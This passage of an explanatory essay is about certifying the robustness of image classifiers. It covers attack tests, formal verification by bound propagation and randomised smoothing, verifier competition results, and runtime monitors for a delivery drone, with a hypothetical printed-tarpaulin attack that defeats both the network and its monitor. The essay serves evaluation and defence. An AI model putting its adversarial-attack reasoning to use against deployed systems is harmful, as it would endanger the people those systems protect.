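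A similar statement for an image classifier might be: "Two specialists with full access to the model worked for fifteen days and could not lower its robust accuracy below 60% at an L-infinity bound of 8." This would remain true even if someone found a better attack a month later. It would also be more useful to a buyer than the 60% figure alone, because a buyer who expects only casual attackers could accept less testing effort than a bank could.

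Athalye and colleagues argue that a model is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds of computation instead of one, and that it makes little sense to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. A rating of attack effort should therefore give little weight to computing time and more to skill and access. A query limit can still be reasonable where the vendor actually restricts access, because the attacker can't get around it by buying a faster computer.

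An attack can also take much less effort once someone publishes the method. Tramèr and colleagues needed expertise to defeat the thirteen defences they studied, but they released the code for all their attacks, and a beginner can now run it. Smart-card evaluators account for this by rating the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. A robustness rating would need to do the same, and to rate the effort of repeating an attack as low once its code is public.

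### Expiry dates

A measured robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy anyone had found by the day of the test. An expiry date on a certificate would account for attacks improving while the product stays the same, so it serves a different purpose from retesting after a model update.

A fixed validity period for certificates is hard to choose. Athalye and colleagues published their attacks on the 2018 defences in February of that year, before the conference took place, so even a six-month certificate would still have been valid after most of the defences' claims were refuted. Adversarial training held up much better. The model that scored 47% in their study scored 44.04% in the early RobustBench table, nearly three years later. A certification body could allow a longer period for methods with a record like this and a shorter one for designs that nobody outside the company has studied.

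Certification would also need a rule for attacks published while a certificate is still valid. If a new attack defeats a similar product, the certification body could suspend the certificate until the laboratory has tried that attack. If the model hasn't changed, the laboratory wouldn't need to repeat the full test. A picture that has already fooled the classifier still counts as a failure, so in the opening example the laboratory would have to run the new attack on only the 6,000 pictures that survived the earlier attacks.

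## Can a mathematical guarantee take the place of testing?

An attack test gives an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy, and mathematical proofs can give a lower limit. The lower limit is the proved accuracy ("certified accuracy" in research papers), which is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which a program has proved that no change within the perturbation bound alters the label.

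### Bound propagation

Bound propagation replaces a single input with a range of inputs and calculates the range of outputs that can result. For example, one unit of a network might take inputs *x* and *y* and output 2*x* − *y*, with any output above 0.4 meaning "stop sign". At *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.2, the output is 0.8.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. Then *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is lowest when *x* is smallest and *y* is largest, and highest in the opposite case:

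- lowest output: 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5
- highest output: 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

The whole range is above 0.4, and this proves the decision is stable. If the attacker may change each input by 0.2, the lowest output is 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is below 0.4, so the proof fails.

Each end of the range lies three times the permitted change away from 0.8, because the weights 2 and −1 add up to 3 when their signs are ignored. The largest change the method can tolerate here is therefore 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a whole layer, using a matrix of weights. For a classifier with many labels, the program bounds the difference between the correct label's score and each other score. If all the differences stay above zero, no permitted change can alter the label.

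Bound propagation is one of the formal methods that ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers, so it needs access to the network's weights.

### Why large networks are harder

For a single unit the calculated range is exact, but over several layers it becomes too wide. Suppose the first layer has two units, *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*, and the next layer calculates *u* − *v*. With the same starting values and a permitted change of 0.1, *u* lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and *v* between 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting one range from the other gives an output between 0 and 0.8. But the true range is 0.2 to 0.6, because *u* − *v* equals 2*y*.

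The calculated range is twice as wide as the true one because the method calculates the lower end using 0.4 for *x* in one unit and 0.6 in the other. If the decision threshold were 0.1, no attack could succeed, but the method couldn't prove it. This extra width can build up from layer to layer until the range covers every possible answer.

More exact methods divide the problem into cases. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When a unit's input could be either positive or negative, the program can treat the two cases separately and get tighter bounds for each. Thirty such units can produce 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Good programs use a strategy called branch and bound to rule out most of them early. But the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially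 with the size of the network (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*). A program that reaches its time limit gives no answer for that picture.

A third approach limits how steeply the output can change. In the first example, an L2 change of length *d* moves the output 2*x* − *y* by at most √(2² + 1²) × *d*, or about 2.24*d*. The output starts 0.4 above the threshold, so no L2 change shorter than 0.4 / 2.24, about 0.18, can alter the decision. The factor 2.24 is the unit's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a limit for the whole network, but in ordinary networks it is usually far too high to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds networks whose layers all have a constant of at most 1. Once the constant is known, a proof takes a single run of the network, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz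 Thinking* (2026).

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the weights. It turns any classifier into a new, smoothed one:

1. Add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every value in the picture.
2. Record the label that the original classifier gives to the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh noise.
4. Return the most common label, and use the counts to calculate *p*, a lower confidence limit on that label's probability under noise.

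The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change with an L2 distance below

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For *p* = 0.99 that point is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16.

The formula works because an attacker who moves the picture also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and most of the old cloud overlaps with the new one. In the worst case, a move of length *d* lowers the top label's probability from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, the probability falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.5, to 63% after a move of 1, and to 50% after a move of 1.16, beyond which another label could win.

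A radius of 1.16 is small for a large picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only 1.16 / √150,528, or about 0.003, which is three-quarters of a step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The radius is also too small to let an attacker turn a single pixel from black to white, since changing its three colour values from 0 to 1 is a distance of √3, or about 1.73.

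The guarantee is also statistical. To show with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99, the tester needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same label. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to about 1.9. At 99.9% confidence, up to one in every 1,000 proofs could be false on average.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5, the typical change to each value is half the full brightness range. Reducing σ to 0.12 leaves a clearer picture, but the radius at *p* = 0.99 falls to 0.28.

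A laboratory could smooth a commercial service from outside, through the same API that IEEE 3129 uses. Sending 100,000 copies of each of 10,000 pictures would take a billion calls, which would cost a million dollars at one dollar per thousand. The guarantee would apply only to the smoothed version, so a customer who sends one picture and gets one ordinary answer would not have it unless the provider built smoothing into the service. Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes tests on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, with a proved accuracy of 77.0% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3. L1 distance is the sum of all the changes, so this bound allows an average change of a quarter of a brightness level per value.

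### The best proved accuracies

The next table compares proved accuracy with ordinary accuracy for some of the strongest recent models. The L∞ (L-infinity) results come from De Palma and from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), and the L2 results come from Hu and colleagues.

| Pictures | Bound (0–1 scale) | Ordinary accuracy | Proved accuracy | Source |
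|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | L∞, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | L∞, 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L2, 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | Hu and colleagues |
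| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The L2 figures look better partly because the bound is tighter. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 gives an L2 distance of 111/255, three times the L2 bound in the table. De Palma notes that Lipschitz methods do better than the second row on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the leading methods for L2 bounds, but Hu and colleagues compare their ImageNet results only with other Lipschitz networks.

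Progress since 2025 has been uneven. BRONet, a Lipschitz network from that year, had a proved accuracy of 78.3% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 bound of 36/255, about three points below the new figure. On ImageNet at the same bound, it reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and some synthetic training images. Hu and colleagues improved on that result by half a point, using two billion parameters and no synthetic images. Their improvement was much larger at a bound of 1, where the previous Lipschitz result in their comparison was 14.2%.

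Developers pay for provability with ordinary accuracy. De Palma compared pairs of networks with the same design. He trained the first of each pair on attacked pictures, and the second to keep its bounds tight as well, using the first as its teacher. He then attacked both with AutoAttack and gave a verifier up to 600 seconds per picture to find a proof. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 2/255, the results were:

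| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Proved accuracy, first 500 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attacked pictures | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Also trained for tight bounds | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |

The first network may well be more robust, but the proof covers only six of the 500 pictures, so its true robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 73%. For the second, the gap between proved accuracy and accuracy under attack is only about six points. A buyer who chose by attack results would take the first network, while insisting on proof would mean taking the second and accepting more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The choice is starker at 8/255, where the leading RobustBench model's accuracy under AutoAttack is about twice the best proved figure in the table.

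### What the verification competitions measure

Since 2020, researchers have compared their proof programs, or verifiers, in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 results cover 13 verifiers and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and a verifier solves it by finding a proof or a valid counterexample.

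The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Counterexamples count as solutions and the organisers' collection isn't a random sample, so the 94% is not a robust accuracy. For some benchmarks, the proposers had removed pictures that a simple method could already verify.

The harder problems show how much the time limit matters. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained to be provable, on which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 2,994, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without an answer. Two of those networks, both for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, can't be ranked as a result:

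| Network | Proved | Timed out | Possible range of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wider | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

A certificate based only on proved accuracy would rank the standard network almost six points above the wider one, even though the wider one might be more robust.

Most of the networks are also small. The competition's two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but its benchmark contains only 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change.

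A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94 and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample is less dangerous than a false proof. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave no such answers and came second.

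False proofs are hard to catch because the organisers don't know the right answer to most problems in advance. They discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. In 2026 the organisers therefore checked every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and they acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results in another. A certifier could reduce these risks by running two independently written verifiers and recording the software and hardware that the product uses. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

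### Beyond small changes to pixels

Some of the competition's benchmarks describe more realistic changes, and the verifiers did well on them. In one, a camera moves or turns slightly in a room. The researchers calculated the range of values each pixel can take during the movement, and used the verifiers to try to prove that the label holds across that range. The best tools solved 99 of 100 problems, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples. But the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot travelling at one metre per second covers in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

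In another benchmark, a generative model slants handwritten digits, and tools must determine whether a classifier still classifies them correctly. Several tools solved all 72 problems, and 64 of the answers were proofs. These proofs cover only the slanted digits that the generative model can produce, so their relevance to real handwriting depends on how realistic those digits are.

The safeNLP benchmark applies the idea to sentences, where small distances are hard to define. It converts generated paraphrases of each sentence into lists of 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains all the lists. The two best tools proved that the classifier gave the right answer throughout the box in 418 of 1,080 cases, and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and the box may leave out paraphrases that were not generated.

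### The case against treating a proof as security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), who work on these methods, argue in *Position* that robustness guarantees do not yet make a model secure and may harm security if users misunderstand them.

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that the radius is only a distance within which the label is guaranteed not to change, although researchers often present it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The picture at the centre may already be an adversarial example, in which case the guarantee applies to the wrong label. A radius therefore doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the picture. They also imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would give each input a radius of 0.34, although the classifier has learned nothing.

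A guarantee for one distance may be much weaker for another. For a picture with *d* values, an L2 radius of *r* guarantees an L-infinity radius of only *r* / √*d*, which is why 1.16 shrank to 0.003 in the example above. Rotating or shifting a picture moves it a long way by either measure, even when a person hardly notices. These guarantees also don't cover other attacks, such as planting a hidden trigger during training or stealing the model.

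The radii may also help attackers, because anyone who sees the radius for a picture learns how far away to start looking for an adversarial example. Earlier work by Cullen and others used radii to guide attacks in this way. A company that believes its model has guaranteed protection may also neglect other defences, making the guarantee what the paper calls "security theater".

The first two points follow from the definitions, and the paper states them as theorems. The third rests on published attacks. The claim about complacency is plausible but less well supported, because Cullen and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees and offer no study of companies that bought or used a model with proved robustness.

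They recommend that researchers and developers:

- present a guarantee as an assurance limited to a stated threat model, bound and type of data
- show the radii only to people with trusted access to the model
- report the memory and computing time that a method needs, and how easily several machines can share the work
- test on data that resembles the intended use, and explain what a given radius means there
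- treat a guarantee as one control among several in an organisation's risk management
- develop open code that outsiders can audit

### How defenders of the methods can reply

Cullen and colleagues anticipate the reply that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect careless presentation to undo the benefit. This is a reason to word guarantees carefully, and a certificate that states the bound and the threat model would already follow their first recommendation.

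Wrong answers are also less of a problem in a certification test than in daily use. The laboratory knows the true label of every test picture, so it can leave out proofs that protect wrong answers, as proved accuracy does. The classifier that always gives the same label would score only 10% on ten equally common classes, however large its radii were. Once the product is in use, nobody has the true labels, so the criticism applies in full.

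Even then, the radius still has some use. Suppose a picture arrives with a radius of 1.16, and an attacker has altered it by less than that. The original picture lies within the radius, so it would have received the same label. This is real protection under a threat model that rules out larger changes, and Cullen and colleagues agree that the prediction stays constant in that case. Whether it helps in practice depends on whether attackers have any reason to stay within the bound.

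Leaked radii are a limited danger for the same reason. An attacker who knows them may need less searching to find a successful attack outside the bound, but still can't find one inside it. A provider can keep the radii private, although an attacker with a copy of the model could calculate them.

A new attack can overturn the result of an attack test but not a correct proof, so a certificate based on a proof needs no expiry date to allow for better attacks. The certificate does need a new proof whenever the developer retrains the model.

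### Which claims a proof can support

The table shows what a certifier could conclude if a verifier had proved 6,400 of 10,000 labelled pictures at an L-infinity bound of 2/255.

| Claim | Does the proof support it? |
|---|---|
| No change within the bound makes this version of the network mislabel any of the 6,400 pictures | Yes, if the verifier and its arithmetic are sound |
| Future attacks within the bound will also fail on those pictures | Yes, until the network changes |
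| About 64% of new pictures from the same source have the same protection | Yes, with a margin of error of about one percentage point |
| The other 3,600 pictures are vulnerable | No, some may only lack a proof |
| The label on a customer's new picture is right | No |
| A sticker or printed patch can't fool the network | No, because it changes a few pixels by far more than 2/255 |
| The label survives rotation or a change of viewpoint | No, unless a separate proof models that movement |
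| The network still answers correctly when the content of the picture changes | No, a new scene needs a new label and its own proof |
| Nobody planted a hidden trigger in the training data | No |

The certifier would also have to check where the proof begins. If the service compresses or resizes each picture before the network receives it, a bound on the network's input doesn't directly apply to the picture the customer uploads. The proof would have to cover those steps, or the certificate would have to state that the guarantee starts after them.

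The certifier still has to test everything in the table that the proof leaves open. An attack test on the 3,600 unproved pictures would show how many have a real weakness within the bound, and it could skip the 6,400 that no such attack can defeat. Patches, rotations and changes in content need separate tests, with threat models that describe them.

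## What if a model cannot be shown to be robust?

Attack tests can miss stronger attacks, and proofs cover only limited changes to the input. A certifier can instead judge the whole product, assume that the model inside it will sometimes be wrong, and ask how often a wrong answer leads to harm. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers one version of this approach, in which non-AI safety functions keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

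### A drone with an independent monitor

Take a delivery drone, with invented figures throughout. It has a camera and a neural network that labels each patch of ground below "clear" or "not clear", and it heads for the largest clear patch. A separate computer, the monitor, has its own laser scanner, which measures the distance to thousands of points on the ground. The monitor permits a landing only if three conditions hold:

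- The patch is level to within 10 cm.
- Nothing in it has moved for three seconds.
- It is at least three metres wide.

If any condition fails, the monitor makes the drone hover while the network proposes another patch. After two minutes of hovering, the monitor sends it back to the depot. Engineers call this kind of check, made while the system is operating, runtime assurance.

The monitor can't distinguish a lawn from a car park, and it will reject some good sites. But a programmer wrote its rule, so the older methods of certifying software apply to it but not to the network. Four test cases, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which exactly one fails, show that each condition affects the decision.

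### When the two parts fail independently

Suppose a fleet of these drones makes 100,000 landings a year. The network picks an unsafe patch 1% of the time, and the monitor would pass 2% of unsafe patches. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

The fleet would make about 20 unsafe landings a year, compared with 1,000 without the monitor.

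Assuming independence also greatly reduces the number of tests needed. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one landing in 5,000 is unsafe, a tester needs about 15,000 landings without an unsafe one. Testing the parts separately takes about 300 choices by the network and 150 unsafe patches for the monitor, again without a failure and with 95% confidence in each result. Neither of these smaller tests checks the independence assumption on which the reduction depends.

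Fog can break it, because fog interferes with both cameras and lasers. In the next table, the yearly failure rates of the two parts are still 1% and 2%, but both parts do worse on the same days.

| Weather | Landings | Network picks an unsafe patch | Monitor passes an unsafe patch | Unsafe landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5,000 | 10% | 20% | 100 |
| Clear | 95,000 | 0.53% | 1.05% | 5 |
| Whole year | 100,000 | 1% | 2% | 105 |

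The fleet now makes five times as many unsafe landings as the simple multiplication predicts. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the network has failed).

The second factor equals the monitor's ordinary 2% only if the failures are independent. It can be as high as 100%, in which case the monitor prevents nothing.

### An attacker who can defeat both parts

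Someone who wants to wreck the drone could cover a pit with a tarpaulin printed with a pattern that makes the network output "clear". The laser scanner would measure a wide, level surface with nothing moving on it. If the pattern fools the network 80% of the time, and the monitor passes the tarpaulin in 90% of those cases, the attack succeeds in 72% of attempts. The one-in-5,000 figure from ordinary flights doesn't predict this rate, because the attacker has chosen a case in which both parts are likely to fail. An adaptive attack would take the monitor into account from the start.

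The monitor is much more useful against an attacker who can reach only the network, for example by altering the camera's pictures before they reach it. Even if the network picks an unsafe patch every time, the monitor stops 98% of the landings. This argument requires no evidence that the network is robust. But to keep unsafe landings to one in 5,000 under such an attack, the monitor would have to miss at most 0.02% of unsafe patches, instead of 2%.

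The designer therefore has to ask what the two parts share. A different type of sensor helps, but if both computers accept software updates from the same server, an intruder on that server can change both. The fallback may also have weaknesses, since a drone that returns by satellite navigation could follow a forged signal to a place the attacker chose. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024), from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes work on extending runtime assurance to security. The work starts with drone fleets, partly because drones are exposed to such risks.

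A security test should use the complete drone and count unsafe landings instead of wrong labels. The testers should know the monitor's three conditions, because a determined attacker could work them out by watching which sites the drone refuses.

### IEEE's documents on safe failure

Four IEEE documents take this approach. None of their public descriptions mentions a deliberate attacker, although the full texts may.

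| Document | Type | Status | Use for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7009-2024 | Standard | Published July 2024 | Designing the hover and the return |
| P7009.1 | Standard | Authorised November 2024, current status unclear | Stepping in when the drone behaves oddly |
| P2817 | Guide | Draft, authorised until 31 December 2026 | Planning how to check the parts and the whole |
| IEEE 2846-2022 | Standard | Published April 2022 | None directly, since it covers road vehicles |

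The closest match is IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, which ensures that a failing system ends up in a state that does no unacceptable harm. Its abstract describes a technical baseline of methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms (IEEE, 2024). Anyone can read the 45-page standard for free through an IEEE programme, according to *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the literature behind it by Wallace, the working group's chair.

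The standard's original authorisation, IEEE's *P7009* (2017), called for procedures to test how safely a system fails, grade it on a scale from weak to strong, and certify the result. Such a scale could have rated a drone that returns to its depot above one that drops where it is. The published standard's abstract mentions neither the scale nor certification, so a buyer should check the full text before relying on the standard for either.

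The authorisation also refers to systems that keep operating after an "intended or unintended malfunction", and an intended malfunction could be sabotage. Other documents from the group suggest a concern with accidents. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) attributes failures to environmental stresses, a system's inadequate model of its environment, and worn components. The search terms that Wallace lists for the group's literature review include "harm", "risk" and "robust", but none for attacks or security. The list is weak evidence, because it did not limit what the group could read.

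P7009.1 would add ways to intervene when a system in operation behaves anomalously. IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* presents them as part of an organisation's safety management. They could help if the drone began to circle or drift, but they would do little about the tarpaulin, because a drone descending onto a surface that both sensors report as safe is not behaving anomalously. IEEE listed the project as active in January 2026, but by June its page for 7009 showed no active project for the working group. IEEE's listed decisions for June to September 2026 include neither an approval nor a withdrawal of the project.

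P2817 is a draft guide to verification, which means checking that a system does what its specification requires. According to IEEE, it would help users build a verification process suited to their own system and resources, and would advise them on runtime assurance and on supplying evidence for certification. As a guide, it would impose no requirements. Arab, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems*, explain why full verification is hard to achieve and expect the guide to be published this year. In June, Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, described the draft as nearly complete after six years. The committee has until the end of December, when the extension recommended in IEEE SA's *NesCom recommendations* (2025) runs out.

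### Assumptions about other drivers

IEEE 2846 covers the rules an automated car uses to decide whether it is driving safely. These rules need assumptions about what other road users might do, and the standard sets a minimum list of those assumptions for certain scenarios. They describe how people and vehicles move, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022).

Suppose an automated car follows another at 20 metres per second, and its designers assume that the car in front will never brake harder than 8 m/s². The automated car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

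- The car in front stops within 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
- The automated car needs 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6), or about 43 metres.

It must therefore stay at least 18 metres behind. An engineer can check this calculation completely, but it protects nobody if the camera system fails to recognise the car in front. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. An error caused by an attack on the image classifier would therefore be outside the scope. A driver who brakes or swerves to cause a crash might also be outside it, because the assumptions cover only "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour.

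The group has since extended the standard to more scenarios and road users. The IEEE ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) states that the approved draft of this amendment, 2846a, was on sale and would be formally published that summer. It also lists a finished recommended practice, IEEE 3321, for applying the assumptions. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators occasionally attend as observers.

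### How aviation deals with parts that may fail

In aviation, how strictly a component is checked depends on what its failure would do to the aircraft. Tambon and colleagues describe DO-178C, the main document for airborne software, as working this way. For the drone, this could mean strict criteria for the monitor and looser ones for the network, if the monitor does prevent the network's errors from causing a crash.

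They also describe an alternative to DO-178C from the US Federal Aviation Administration, called Overarching Properties, which may suit machine learning better. It asks for three things:

- **Intent:** the developer has defined the desired behaviour correctly and completely.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves that way under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Acceptability:** any part that the intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

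Tambon and colleagues found no clear checklist for these properties, which made them harder to enforce. They found little sign that the properties had been widely adopted by 2021. An applicant and an authority could also disagree about whether a printed tarpaulin is a foreseeable operating condition.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first issued guidance for what it calls Level 1 machine learning, which assists a person. It has since extended the guidance to systems that work in a team with a person. A drone that picks its own landing site without a pilot would go beyond both, but two ideas from the guidance are still useful for the drone example.

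The first is the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which the system may operate. For the drone, it might specify daylight, wind below 10 metres per second, no snow and visibility of at least one kilometre. The developer then has to collect training and test pictures from across that range, and the drone has to detect when conditions fall outside it. If the visibility limit grounds the fleet in all the fog in the table above, unsafe landings fall from 105 a year to about five.

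A domain that lists only weather and light does not protect against the tarpaulin, which works best on a clear day. But the developer could restrict landings to fenced yards that staff inspect every morning. This would make it harder for an attacker to put anything in front of the camera, though it would not make the network more robust.

The second idea is learning assurance. Ordinary aviation software lets an auditor trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, which is impossible with learned weights. Learning assurance asks instead for evidence about each stage of the work:

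1. The developer derives requirements for the network from those for the drone, such as an error rate of at most 1% within the domain.
2. The developer collects and labels pictures, checks that they cover the domain, and keeps the test pictures apart from the training pictures.
3. The developer trains the network and records the design, the settings and the results.
4. Testers check the trained network against its requirements on the pictures set aside.
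5. The developer installs the network on the drone's computer, and testers confirm that it still behaves the same way there.

This would catch many ordinary mistakes, such as a training set with no winter pictures. Good records of where the data came from would also make it harder to plant a hidden trigger. But a developer can complete all five stages without anyone searching for a pattern that fools the network, unless the first-stage requirements include resistance to attack.

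SAE International's G-34 committee and WG-114, a working group of the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard on the development process for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A process standard sets out how developers should work and what evidence they should keep, so it is unlikely to set a minimum robust accuracy for every network. An applicant should check with either body whether the text is final, because an authority has no settled basis for approval while the draft can still change.

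### Medical devices

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation published *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515:2025), a 26-page consensus report. According to its public abstract, the report covers only threats specific to machine-learning software in devices, not the broader cybersecurity risks that all medical devices face. The abstract does not mention a test or a pass mark.

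Whether a fallback can limit the harm depends on the device. If software that reads X-rays gives an implausible answer, a radiologist can read the image without it, though this takes longer. An insulin pump can't just stop, because the patient still needs insulin. It could return to a fixed dose set by a doctor, but that dose might be dangerous if an attack has just caused the pump to deliver far too much.

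### Where a monitor helps and where it cannot

A monitor can make retraining much easier to handle. If the safety case assumes that the network may always be wrong and relies on the monitor alone, the developer can replace the network without repeating the attack tests. The certifier only has to check that the new version cannot interfere with the monitor and does not cause so many refusals that the drone becomes useless.

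This works for landing because a safe site has to be level and still, and a laser can measure both. Many other tasks have no such simple check. Checking whether a face-recognition service has missed a fraudster requires recognising the face by some other means. A second model could do that, but it might fail on the same pictures, as transfer attacks between similar models show. A person could also check, but then the service saves less work.

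An attacker can also target the fallback. Someone who ties balloons to a fence beside the landing site can make the monitor reject the site every day. The drone stays safe, but the customer gets no parcels. If the operator then loosens the monitor's conditions, the attacker has weakened the protection without touching the network.

The hardest cases have no safe state to return to. Suppose a drone has enough power for 30 minutes and the customer is 12 minutes away. After the flight out and a two-minute hover, it has 16 minutes of power left, which is enough for the return in still air. If the wind rises and the return takes 17 minutes, the drone will have to land on the way, even if the monitor detects that the ground there is unsafe. The monitor therefore has to compare the remaining power with the wind throughout the flight and trigger the return earlier, which in bad weather could mean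 before the drone reaches the customer.

Under University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems, developers should define and validate a "minimum risk strategy" for operation outside the intended conditions. The drone's strategy could be to descend slowly onto the nearest site from a list of flat roofs and empty fields along the route. A certifier could test how often the drone reaches one of these sites, but would also have to decide how much damage is acceptable when it doesn't.
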